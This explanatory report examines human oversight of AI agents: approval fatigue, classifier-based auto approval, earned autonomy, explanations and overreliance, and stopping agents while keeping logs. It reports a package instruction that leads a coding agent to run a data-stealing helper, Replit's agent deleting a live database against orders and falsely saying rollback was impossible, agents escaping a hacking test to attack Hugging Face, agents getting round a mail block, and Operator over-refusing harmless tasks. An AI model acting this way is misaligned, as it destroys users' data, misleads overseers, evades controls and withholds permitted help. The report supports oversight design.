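In a commentary with the same title as the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Willison (2026) agrees that constant prompts don't make people safe, but objects that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation. In one example, a software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a helper program before testing, and the helper steals the developer's data. The command to run the helper looks ordinary, and Willison can't see how any version of the classifier would stop it. A person reading the prompt would probably approve it too. Willison would therefore rather limit what an agent can reach, so that a bad command has nothing to steal.

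Anthropic offers a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent can do little damage, but says that each new capability needs configuring and that work requiring network access breaks the isolation. It also says that its classifier is no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and that switching to automatic checking is "arguably a regression" for a developer who reads every command. By October 2026 it was nevertheless extending automatic checking to most of its Claude apps for individuals and teams, although the published test data cover only Claude Code.

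### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Approving each action is only one way to supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts.

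The company thinks that as people gain experience, they stop approving actions in advance and instead watch the agent work, stepping in when something goes wrong. It concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

The interruptions are weaker evidence of vigilance than they seem. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the categories don't show how many. The interruption rate is also measured per turn, so if turns without prompts contain more actions, interruptions per action may have stayed the same or fallen.

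The users who reached 750 sessions are also unusual. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so these users had run about five sessions a day. They may have trusted the agent more from the start. Anthropic adds that software is easy to test before release, so the same habits might be riskier in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

People also supervise agents less on harder tasks. Among customers who connect their own software to Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude Code partly compensates by asking for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty, as the agent in the off-switch game does, and Anthropic warns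 that it may not stop at the right moments.

### Choosing when to ask

The usual answer to approval fatigue is to ask less often and about the right things. Singapore's regulator, the IMDA, has four triggers for a prompt, which Bengio and colleagues list as high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and boundaries that the user sets. With invented numbers, they might work like this for the billing agent, which sends 300 emails a day:

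| Trigger | Rule for the billing agent | Prompts a day |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes decision | Refunds above €200 | 4 |
| Irreversible action | Any email to a customer | 300 |
| Outlier behaviour | A draft that replaces a blocked one | 15 |
| User-defined boundary | Emails to customers with a lawyer | 1 |

The rule in the second row cancels the benefit of the others. Irreversible steps are rare for a coding agent. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, 0.8% appeared irreversible, and its example of one is an email to a customer. An agent that only writes to customers would therefore trigger a prompt for every email. If an outbox held each email for ten minutes, the employee could still stop it, and the company could drop the second rule. That would leave 20 prompts a day, which would take 20 minutes at one minute each, instead of five hours. The outbox protects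 customers only if something leads the employee to check a bad email within those ten minutes, so the other rules have to flag bad emails reliably.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale. It recommends that the system refuse by default when a supervisor is unreachable or no approval rule covers what the agent is attempting. This is safe for a refund, which can wait until morning, but less safe for a driverless taxi waiting for approval in an intersection.

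Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of the IMDA's case studies, reads files without asking. It needs approval to change them, and that approval lasts for the session. Approval of a shell command can last permanently for a project or a command. Allowing longer approval for shell commands is odd because they can do more damage than edits, although CodeBuddy asks again when a later command of an approved type looks suspicious. Tencent presumably chose this because developers run the same commands hundreds of times and would tire of approving each one.

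OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser on a person's behalf, had three levels of safeguards. It asked for confirmation before an action with real consequences, such as buying something or sending an email. On sensitive sites, such as email services, it required the user to watch and paused if they became inactive or left the page. It refused some tasks, including bank transfers.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that, without safeguards, Operator's model made 13 errors in 100 typical tasks. Eight were easy to reverse. The other five were irreversible to some degree or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. In a test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it, and OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. OpenAI later reported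 a 94% confirmation rate for a newer model, which asked before every financial transaction in the test.

These percentages measure how often the agent asked, not how often the user noticed a mistake. If Operator's users had been as inattentive as the testers in the coding study, confirmations would have stopped only about 13% of errors (0.92 × 0.136). They probably did better, because "Should I send this email to Anna?" is easier to judge than a shell command, and users know whom they meant to write to. Even so, a 90% reduction requires users to catch almost every error. Similarly, a person can meet the watching requirement by keeping a page open and active without following what the agent does on it.

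Refusal is the only tier that fatigue can't weaken, and users spend no time on prompts. But people have to do the refused tasks themselves, sometimes including harmless ones that the system refuses by mistake. OpenAI found that Operator refused harmless requests much more often than its ordinary chat model did.

### One dangerous command in a hundred

Suppose a coding session contains 100 actions that could each trigger a prompt, and one would irreversibly delete a customer database. A developer could approve each action, let a classifier decide, or review the plan and then only the irreversible steps. Anthropic does not report how long a prompt takes, so this example uses assumed times of 15 seconds for an ordinary prompt, three minutes to read the plan and one minute to examine an irreversible step.

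Under per-action approval, the developer spends 25 minutes answering 100 prompts at 15 seconds each. People catch about 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and about 5% in the last 50. If the session's one dangerous command is equally likely to come at any point, the average catch rate is 11%, which leaves 0.89 expected misses per session.

The classifier takes almost none of the user's time. It misses 11% of dangerous actions if the danger is as plain as in the experiment, and 17% if it resembles the real cases from March. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it blocks a safe action in about two sessions out of five, and the agent usually finds another way.

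The third design is hardest to estimate. At a rate of 0.8%, a session of 100 actions contains about one irreversible step, here the deletion, so the developer spends four minutes. The plan won't help, because it wouldn't mention the deletion. The result then depends on whether the system recognises the step as irreversible, for which 92% is a reasonable guess from Operator, and on whether she spots the problem when it asks. Nobody has measured how well people do when they see one prompt instead of a hundred, so the table tries three rates:

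| Design | Developer's time per session | Deletions in 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 25 minutes | 890 |
| Classifier | Almost none | 110 to 170 |
| Plan and irreversible steps, she catches 17% | 4 minutes | 840 |
| Plan and irreversible steps, she catches 50% | 4 minutes | 540 |
| Plan and irreversible steps, she catches 90% | 4 minutes | 170 |

Approving every action is the worst choice for both protection and delay. Over 1,000 sessions, the developer would spend 417 hours to prevent 110 deletions, or nearly four hours for each. Selective review with a 50% catch rate would take about nine minutes per deletion prevented. However, these figures assume that every session contains a destructive command, and most don't. If only one in a hundred does, preventing a deletion would take about 380 hours when approving every action and 15 hours with selective review. Whether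 either is worth it depends on how much harm losing a database would do.

In the third design, the developer would have to catch 97% of the dangerous steps she is asked about to match the classifier's 110 misses, because the system asks about only 92% of irreversible steps. If she also reviewed the irreversible steps that the classifier allowed and caught half of the dangerous ones she saw, deletions would fall from 110 to about 60. That assumes she is as likely to notice a problem the classifier missed as one it caught, but in the experiment people did much worse on the commands it had missed.

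The example also leaves out reversible damage. Under selective review, a harmful but reversible command would run without a prompt, and the company would have to roll it back.

### Autonomy that an agent earns

Several frameworks propose requiring many approvals at first and fewer as an agent proves reliable. Bengio and colleagues advise developers to base any increase in autonomy on performance data rather than grant it by default. Many users already reduce approvals informally, but a developer who clicks "don't ask again" may be acting out of irritation, without evidence that the agent is reliable.

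If an employee has reviewed n emails and found no errors, she can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. To show that fewer than one email in 1,000 is wrong, the energy company needs to review 3,000 emails without finding an error, which takes ten working days at 300 a day.

An employee's approvals are evidence that an agent is reliable only if she would have noticed its errors. If she catches 13.6% of them, as the testers did, 3,000 reviews that found no errors are worth only about 408, and the agent's error rate could be as high as 3/408, or about 7 in 1,000. That would mean up to two wrong emails a day, when the company thinks there is at most one every three days. Approval fatigue therefore makes the agent look more reliable than it is, and the approval record becomes a poor basis for removing the prompts. The company can avoid this by having someone slowly re-examine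 a random few hundred of the approved emails, away from the queue. It would also have to restart the count whenever the agent moves to a new model.

An agent's reliability at one kind of work is weak evidence of its reliability at another. An agent that has sent 3,000 correct emails about duplicate payments may still handle a customer's bankruptcy badly. The IMDA's framework therefore ties limits to particular tools and actions. The company could drop the prompt for refunds under €50 and keep it for any task the agent has rarely done.

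### When a person's presence counts

In a report on AI and the people it affects, published on 14 September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee was writing about automated decisions, such as when a system refuses an application and an official confirms the refusal. It wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to reach their own view. Crick, a UK government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need the authority and enough time to act on that view.

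The coding study supports the committee but suggests that its conditions are incomplete. The testers were professionals to whom the danger should have been plain, and they could read the command and refuse it with one click. Most approved it anyway. A reviewer can have information, independence and authority and still not pay attention, and the number of prompts she faces strongly affects whether she does. If attention counts, a person who approves all 300 emails is less meaningfully involved than one who examines 20.

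Earlier research is consistent with this. Crick cites Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argued that many of them assume abilities people don't reliably have, and that the policies can give false reassurance about flawed systems.

When a classifier checks every action, no person takes part in the decision. That may suit a developer protecting her own files, who mainly wants mistakes caught, but a refused borrower may want more. Crick points to work by Crootof and colleagues, who distinguish several jobs that people do in automated systems, such as correcting errors, justifying decisions, answering for them and slowing the process down. The 13.6% figure measures only error correction. A loan officer who catches few of the model's errors could still hear an applicant explain why her income fell last year and make an exception, if the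 lender lets him.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) does not change the law, but it gave the government two months to respond. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed without any commitments. According to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026), the committee also wants stronger safeguards for automated decisions under the UK's data protection law.

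The ICO, the data protection regulator, may act sooner because it is preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO expects approval thresholds to be proportionate to what an agent could do with personal data, which fits the Singapore triggers. But it also suggests that extra notifications and approval steps may be necessary to keep people informed about how an agent uses their data, even if they add friction. Prompts meant to inform people use up the same attention as prompts meant to prevent harm. If the code requires many informational prompts, organisations could show them as notices that need no click, and pause only for actions that someone should be able to refuse.

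A regulator would also need a way to tell whether a reviewer is meaningfully involved. The IMDA advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers override the system and how quickly they respond. A median response of one second to a long command strongly suggests that the reviewer isn't reading it, but an override rate of 3% could come from a careless reviewer or from a good system. The energy company could settle the question by using the design of Anthropic's experiment. Each day it could plant five faulty drafts among the employee's prompts and block them from going out whatever she clicks. After a month she would have seen about 100 of them, enough to tell a catch rate of 14% from one of 90%.

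## Do explanations help people step in at the right moment?

Explanations help people step in at the right moment if they make the system's mistakes easy to see, and many don't. They are meant to help people understand how a system reached its output, so that they override it when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right. In many controlled experiments, explanations have instead made people accept more of the system's outputs, including wrong ones. Researchers call it overreliance when people accept a wrong output even though they could have noticed the error.

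### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in every earlier study that credited explanations with better decisions, the AI did better alone than with a person. For example, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. In such a setting, anything that makes people agree with the AI raises their score, whether or not they understand it better.

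Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's advice and how confident it was reached 89%, so they corrected some of its errors. People who also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's verdict, reached 88%, which was not significantly different.

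That flat result combines two opposite effects. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions they made people less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, they also improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could recognise its errors without help.

The group also tried an explanation that gave reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and they did not become significantly more accurate.

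### Making mistakes cheaper to find

The clearest evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance comes from five experiments with 731 people, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some versions, an explanation highlighted the AI's path. When the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

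Highlighting the path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest ones, which take a long time to solve by hand. Writing the same path out as directions ("left, up, right") helped no more than giving no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

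Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. In simplified form, if checking always reveals an error, it is worthwhile when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, L is what the person loses by accepting a wrong output and c is the cost of checking. In one experiment, people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right. With the AI wrong a fifth of the time, checking was worth about 0.2 cents in the first case and 10 cents in the second, and people relied on wrong advice less when the bonus was higher. A good explanation lowers c.

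Suppose one in 1,000 of the billing agent's emails leaks an account number, and each leak costs the company €500. Checking an email then saves the company 50 cents on average. If an employee paid €30 an hour takes a minute to open and read the attachment, the check also costs 50 cents, so the company only breaks even. If the screen shows the relevant line of the attachment and the check takes ten seconds, it costs about 8 cents. But the company bears the loss from a leak while the employee does the checking, so she may still have little reason to check.

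The maze explanations are unusual because they contain the evidence that refutes them. "Removed the bank details" doesn't let the employee verify anything. For factual questions, links to sources are closer to the highlighted path. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each person saw answers from a fictional AI, half of them wrong. The last column is the average over right and wrong answers:

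| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Participant correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People agreed so often with wrong answers partly because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike, whereas sources raised it for right answers and lowered it for wrong ones. Sources had these effects even though people clicked on one in only about a quarter of cases. When an explanation accompanied the sources, they reduced agreement with wrong answers much less.

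Some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil began with "yes" but later gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People relied less on wrong answers with such explanations. The evidence is limited, since only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had contradictions, but it suggests that a developer who removes contradictions from a model's explanations may also remove a useful warning.

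### Overriding right advice and overriding wrong advice

Stepping in more often helps only if people do so in the right cases. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) separated overrides in the right cases from those in the wrong ones. In their experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical data and was right 75% of the time. Some people also got an explanation in words, some saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the data, and some got both.

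Overall, they overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases. In 20.8% the advice had been right and in 9.7% wrong, so about two overrides in three replaced a right answer with a wrong one. People did have some ability to tell the difference, because they overrode 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. The table gives the results per 100 cars for three of the four groups:

| | Advice only | With explanation | With explanation and separate verdicts |
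|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 50.8 | 53.9 | 58.0 |
| Right advice overridden | 24.2 | 21.1 | 17.0 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 14.1 | 15.0 | 16.1 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 10.9 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| Correct decisions | 62 | 64 | 67 |

Accuracy rose from left to right because people agreed more with the AI, which was usually correct. Someone who accepted all its advice would have been correct 75% of the time, more often than any of the groups.

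Whether the extra information is worth having depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Between the first column and the last, needless overrides fall by 7.2 per 100 cars and accepted errors rise by 2.0, though that rise is small enough to be chance. If both estimates are right, the extra information is worth having only if an accepted error does less than 3.6 times as much harm as a needless override (7.2 / 2.0). That may well hold for used cars. For the refund emails, a needless hold makes the customer wait a short time and a leaked account number does far more harm, so the same shift in behaviour would do more harm than good.

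The separate verdicts had an effect that Mishra and colleagues had not expected. People treated agreement between the photographs and the data as confirmation, although the AI was right equally often when the two conflicted. On cars where the verdicts agreed, showing them cut the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. Showing conflicting verdicts changed almost nothing. Both verdicts came from the same model, so its flaws could affect both. The billing company would face the same problem if it displayed the agent's summary next to a second opinion from the same model. If both missed the PDF, the employee would trust the summary more than if it had appeared alone.

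### Cognitive surrender

People may also stop checking when a fluent answer is available. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. In their first experiment, 359 people answered seven puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. About two thirds of them could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had set to give, at random, either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, with a short rationale.

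People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, or about 51% on average. Their confidence rose more than their accuracy, from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale. Every answer about a puzzle came with a rationale, so the experiment can't show how often people would have followed the answers without one.

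In a later experiment, money and feedback helped people reject wrong advice. Those who earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% for the others, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. A billing employee rarely gets such feedback, because she may never learn that an email she approved contained an account number.

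Stepping in often means admitting uncertainty, as when an employee holds an email because something looks odd. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) finds that people who receive AI advice become less willing to say they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy. The AI in that experiment was wrong almost every time, and nobody has tested whether a mostly reliable AI has the same effect.

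### Evidence in favour of explanations

Reviews of the wider literature are more positive, but they find only modest benefits. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis, concludes that people do better with explained AI advice than with no help, but that explanations add little benefit beyond the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains.

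Two reviews of medical research seem to disagree about whether explanations help. Of the 13 studies of performance in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, 5 found that explanations helped, 6 found no effect and 2 found harm. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports better diagnoses in 23 of 34 studies. The results may differ because many of the imaging studies compared doctors before and after they got AI help. In one, neurosurgical diagnoses improved from 82.5% to 88.5% correct with an AI that included explanations, but the AI's advice might have achieved this without them.

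Explanations can also help people in ways that counting the AI errors people accept misses. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* describes people reading radiology reports who first gave a wrong answer, then switched to the right one after seeing the explanation of an AI prediction that was also wrong. The explanation apparently made them reconsider.

Explanations can also help before the task starts. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments in which domain experts made predictions and could delegate each one to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic judged their own ability more accurately, which led them to delegate more often and more effectively. People can read this kind of explanation when nothing is urgent and learn which cases to watch.

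### How long it takes to read, and how long there is to act

An explanation has to arrive early enough to affect the decision. At 250 words a minute, reading 50 words takes 12 seconds, during which a car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 330 metres. Drivers need time to take over even without an explanation to read. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to resume control from an automated car in non-urgent conditions, and they took roughly 2 to 26 seconds. A driver who has to take over quickly has no time to read a written reason, though a warning sound or a flashing outline around an obstacle may still help.

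Information given in advance doesn't reliably get people to step in at the right moment. As an example of people trusting machines even when warned not to, The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* cites an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. It also cites researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. A driver who gets an explanation too late to use it is in that position, because the record would suggest that she had been informed.

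Office work allows more time for each case but involves many more cases. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Reading a 50-word explanation for every grade would have taken more than 16 of those minutes. Many participants tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as learning where the AI was weak and looking for mistakes there. They also wanted to know how the AI reached its decisions. A single briefing at the start would be the best way to tell them.

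Giving people more time doesn't guarantee that they will check an AI's answers more carefully. Shaw and Nave gave some people 30 seconds for each puzzle and others as long as they liked. Those who consulted the chatbot followed 72.3% of its wrong answers with the time limit and 74.6% without it. A longer deadline would presumably help only people who intend to check the answers.

### Is a working stop enough?

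If explanations help so unreliably, one option is to do without them. Kieseberg, Tjoa and Holzinger argue for this approach, which they call "controllable AI". They reason that most people can't explain their own decisions either, and that society copes by noticing bad decisions and correcting them or holding someone responsible. People can likewise notice severe digestive trouble without knowing how digestion works. Controllable AI requires controls that detect when a system deviates too much from its expected behaviour, and ways to recalibrate it or shut it down when that happens.

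Simple checks can detect deviations. A rule could block any refund larger than the customer's payments over the past year, and a simpler model could set the range in which a sensible answer must lie. Both work without the agent's reasons, and fatigue doesn't affect them as it does a person who has answered 50 approval prompts. But such checks catch only deviations that somebody has defined. A rule that scans an email's text misses an account number in an attached PDF, and many loan applications have no agreed right answer to deviate from.

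Herrmann answers an objection that applies to this position, though without naming the position. The objection is that a driver whose car is about to park too close to a tree doesn't need an explanation, because she can simply take the wheel. Herrmann replies that she should know whether the software can't handle the situation or a part has failed, for instance because a camera under the car is dirty. She can clean a camera, but if the software doesn't recognise the area around a tree, she will have to take over every time she parks there.

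Similarly, suppose the billing agent sends a refund to the wrong customer. If the agent misread a correct record, the employee can pause it and handle refunds by hand. If the customer database has merged two people's records, pausing the agent won't help, because the employee will read the same wrong record and make the same mistake. She needs to know which part failed to choose the right intervention.

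Herrmann's point applies less strongly to shutting a system down than to recalibrating it. If stopping is safe, an employee can stop all refunds without knowing the cause and investigate afterwards. But Kieseberg and colleagues' own second requirement includes recalibration, which nobody can do sensibly without knowing what is wrong with the system. In a car on a motorway, even the first response depends on the fault, because braking hard may make things worse when the driver should steer by hand.

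The person also needs narrower information than an account of the model's reasoning. A warning light can show that a camera is dirty, and comparing the agent's input with the original contract can expose a merged record. Both checks come from outside the model, so they avoid the problem that a model's stated reasons may be plausible but unfaithful. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets the requirement at about this level. It argues that an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of what to do and when, control over her own actions, and the right intentions. Explanations are one possible way to supply that knowledge. The overseer can know little else about the system as long as she knows enough to prevent the harm.

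### An agent's wrong account of what could be undone

In July 2025, an AI agent's explanation reportedly misled a user as he was deciding how to respond to its error. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to his posts on X, the agent deleted a live database although he had told it to make no changes, then told him that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin later tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was introducing automatic separation between test and live databases.

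The stop came too late to prevent the deletion, so the useful intervention was the rollback. The agent wrongly claimed that its own platform couldn't restore the data. If Lemkin had believed it, he would have rebuilt by hand data that he could have restored. Delaying the rollback would also have increased the loss, because a rollback usually discards whatever people have added since the saved state.

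By the reasoning of the maze experiments, this claim was worth checking because the loss was large and trying the rollback took little effort. A person who has just lost a database may not see it that way, especially when the system that caused the loss sounds certain. Replit's software could have spared him the decision by listing the available restore points directly from the backup system. The billing company could do the same for its employee by having the payment system, not the agent, report whether a refund can still be cancelled.

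## Can a system be stopped without losing the record of what it did?

Operators can usually stop a system and keep the record of what it did if they block its outgoing actions first, save its state next and shut it down last. Cutting the power at once is faster, but it erases anything in memory that the system had not yet written to disk. Saving that data first preserves it, but the system keeps acting in the meantime.

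Security teams faced the conflict between stopping a system and preserving evidence long before AI agents existed. Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, advise administrators not to shut down a hacked computer until they have collected the evidence, starting with whatever disappears soonest. But delay has risks too. Some teams let an attacker continue inside an isolated environment so that they can watch, and NIST, the US standards institute, warns in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) that the attacker may use that time to break into other systems.

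### What a power cut erases

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank the evidence an AI system leaves by how quickly it vanishes. The table applies the more fragile levels to the billing agent:

| Evidence | Example | After a power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Processor memory | The model's computation for the current step | Lost, and rarely recoverable even before |
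| Context | The complaint, customer record and instructions the model was working from | Lost unless the company logged it |
| Tool calls in transit | A refund request on its way to the payment system | Lost unless something was capturing the traffic |
| The agent program's memory | Its list of finished and unfinished steps | Lost |
| Logs | Requests, replies and errors | Complete up to the last write to disk |

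The model's weights and training data last longest and are often the best evidence of what caused a failure, but they usually stay with the developer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that whoever is harmed first can therefore seldom get the evidence that best explains the harm.

The energy company can't recreate the lost material by running the agent again, because the same input can produce a different output and the developer may have updated the model since. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and the model version, settings and data that produced it. They call their procedure a first scaffold, and nobody has tried it on a collection of real investigations.

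Even written logs can be lost. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examines where the open-source assistant OpenClaw keeps its data. Most of it is in a hidden folder in the user's home directory, but the runtime logs go to the computer's temporary folder, which many systems empty when they restart. They record when a run began, when the agent used a tool and when the run ended. A user who restarts the computer to stop a misbehaving agent could delete these records.

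### Stopping the billing agent in four steps

Suppose the billing agent is clearing a backlog at one email every five seconds. At 14:05 an employee discovers that every attachment contains an account number. The agent's program writes its log to disk once a minute, and copying its full state takes 40 seconds. The order in which she acts determines both the harm and the evidence:

| Order | Emails sent after 14:05 | What the company can examine later |
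|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | 0 | The mail server's copies, and a log that may lack the last 12 emails |
| Save, then cut the power | 8 | Everything the program held |
| Block, save, withdraw passwords, end | 0 | Everything the program held, and anything it tried while blocked |

In the last design, the mail server and the payment system start rejecting the agent's requests at 14:05:00. The agent is still running, but nothing it does reaches a customer. Over the next 40 seconds, a separate program copies the agent's memory, context, unfinished steps and logs to storage that the agent cannot change, and stores a hash of the copy. The company revokes the agent's passwords at 14:05:45 and shuts down the agent at 14:05:50. A recovery program can then deal with any half-finished refunds.

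The company revokes passwords third because doing so may close open sessions that it still wants to copy. But it has to first revoke any password that works from outside its network, since the agent or a thief could use that password to get around the block.

This design depends on how well the block works. If it misses one email in ten, an average of 0.8 emails will get out during the 40 seconds of copying. That may be acceptable for one account number but not for a file containing every customer's. If the employee doesn't know which channels the agent can use, she should cut the power and accept the gaps in the log. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which deals with much graver cases, also distinguishes containing a system from ending it. An out-of-control system may survive in containment for a time, provided that responders remove its ability to operate freely before recovery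 begins.

Blocking can destroy evidence. Brezinski and Killalea warn that some malicious programs wipe their traces when they lose their network connection. They also advise investigators not to trust the programs on the affected machine, so a separate program should do the copying. If the server allows it, the company can suspend the agent's program during the copying so that it cannot react to the block or change its own files.

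Repairs also need to wait for the copy. *AIR* (2026), a system for handling agents' mistakes, has the agent contain the damage, restore a safe state and then end its original task. It extracts information about the incident only after the repair. This is quick and probably suits small errors, such as a file in the wrong folder. In the case of the leaked account numbers, deleting the PDFs still waiting in the outbox would be a sensible repair, but it would also destroy the best evidence of what the agent had done, and the agent itself would be choosing what to delete.

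Understanding what a system did can depend on records that survive after it is stopped, as an incident in July 2026 shows. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when some of its agents escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. In the first account, a single system had strayed from its task. According to later reports, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they had set up themselves, and 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face could stop the attack without an explanation, but investigators could hardly have corrected the first account without records of what the agents did.

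### Why the log is thinnest where something went wrong

Ordinary logs tend to record completed actions, so they can miss interrupted ones. A blocked email never reaches the customer's mail server, so that server has no record of it. Software often retries a failed request automatically and reports only the final success. The approval may be recorded in a different program from the email. A sudden stop may also end the program before it writes its last log entry.

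Nian and colleagues argue that these gaps prevent an auditor from telling a clean run from one in which the agent got round a rule. Four quite different runs of the billing agent could leave the same line in a log of completed actions:

| What happened | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| The only draft contained no bank details, and the employee approved it | Email sent, approved |
| The mail system blocked a draft, the agent deleted the account number, and the employee approved the new version | Email sent, approved |
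| The mail system blocked a draft, the agent moved the number into a PDF, and the employee approved the new version | Email sent, approved |
| The employee refused a draft, the agent put the case back in the queue, and a colleague approved it | Email sent, approved |

Without a record of the blocked drafts, an auditor can't tell which emails to check. If 15 of a day's 300 emails replaced a blocked draft and each email takes five minutes to check, a log that marks those 15 lets her check them in 75 minutes instead of spending 25 hours on all 300.

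Start and end markers like OpenClaw's help, because a run with a start and no end must have stopped early or lost part of its log. They don't show which happened, or whether a person, a crash or a power failure stopped the run. The stop control should therefore write its own log entry with the time, the person who used it, the action it interrupted and the steps still unfinished. If someone restarts the task, the new run needs a reference to the old one, because otherwise a refusal and a second attempt look like two unrelated cases.

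*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) tests how much such references matter. An investigator's finding may cite a record by its identifier, but a reader can check the citation only if the evidence also shows which record the identifier belongs to. The researchers deliberately removed this link, then found that restoring it, without adding any text from the documents, made the citations directly checkable again. The experiment therefore does not show how often deployed systems lose these links. The paper recommends keeping the original tool calls and results, their order, the source of the request and the account of whoever acted.

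The paper also recommends that investigators keep generated accounts recognisable as such. After a stop, the quickest way to find out what happened is to ask the agent for a summary. The company can store the summary but should label it as text the agent wrote afterwards and keep it separate from the log.

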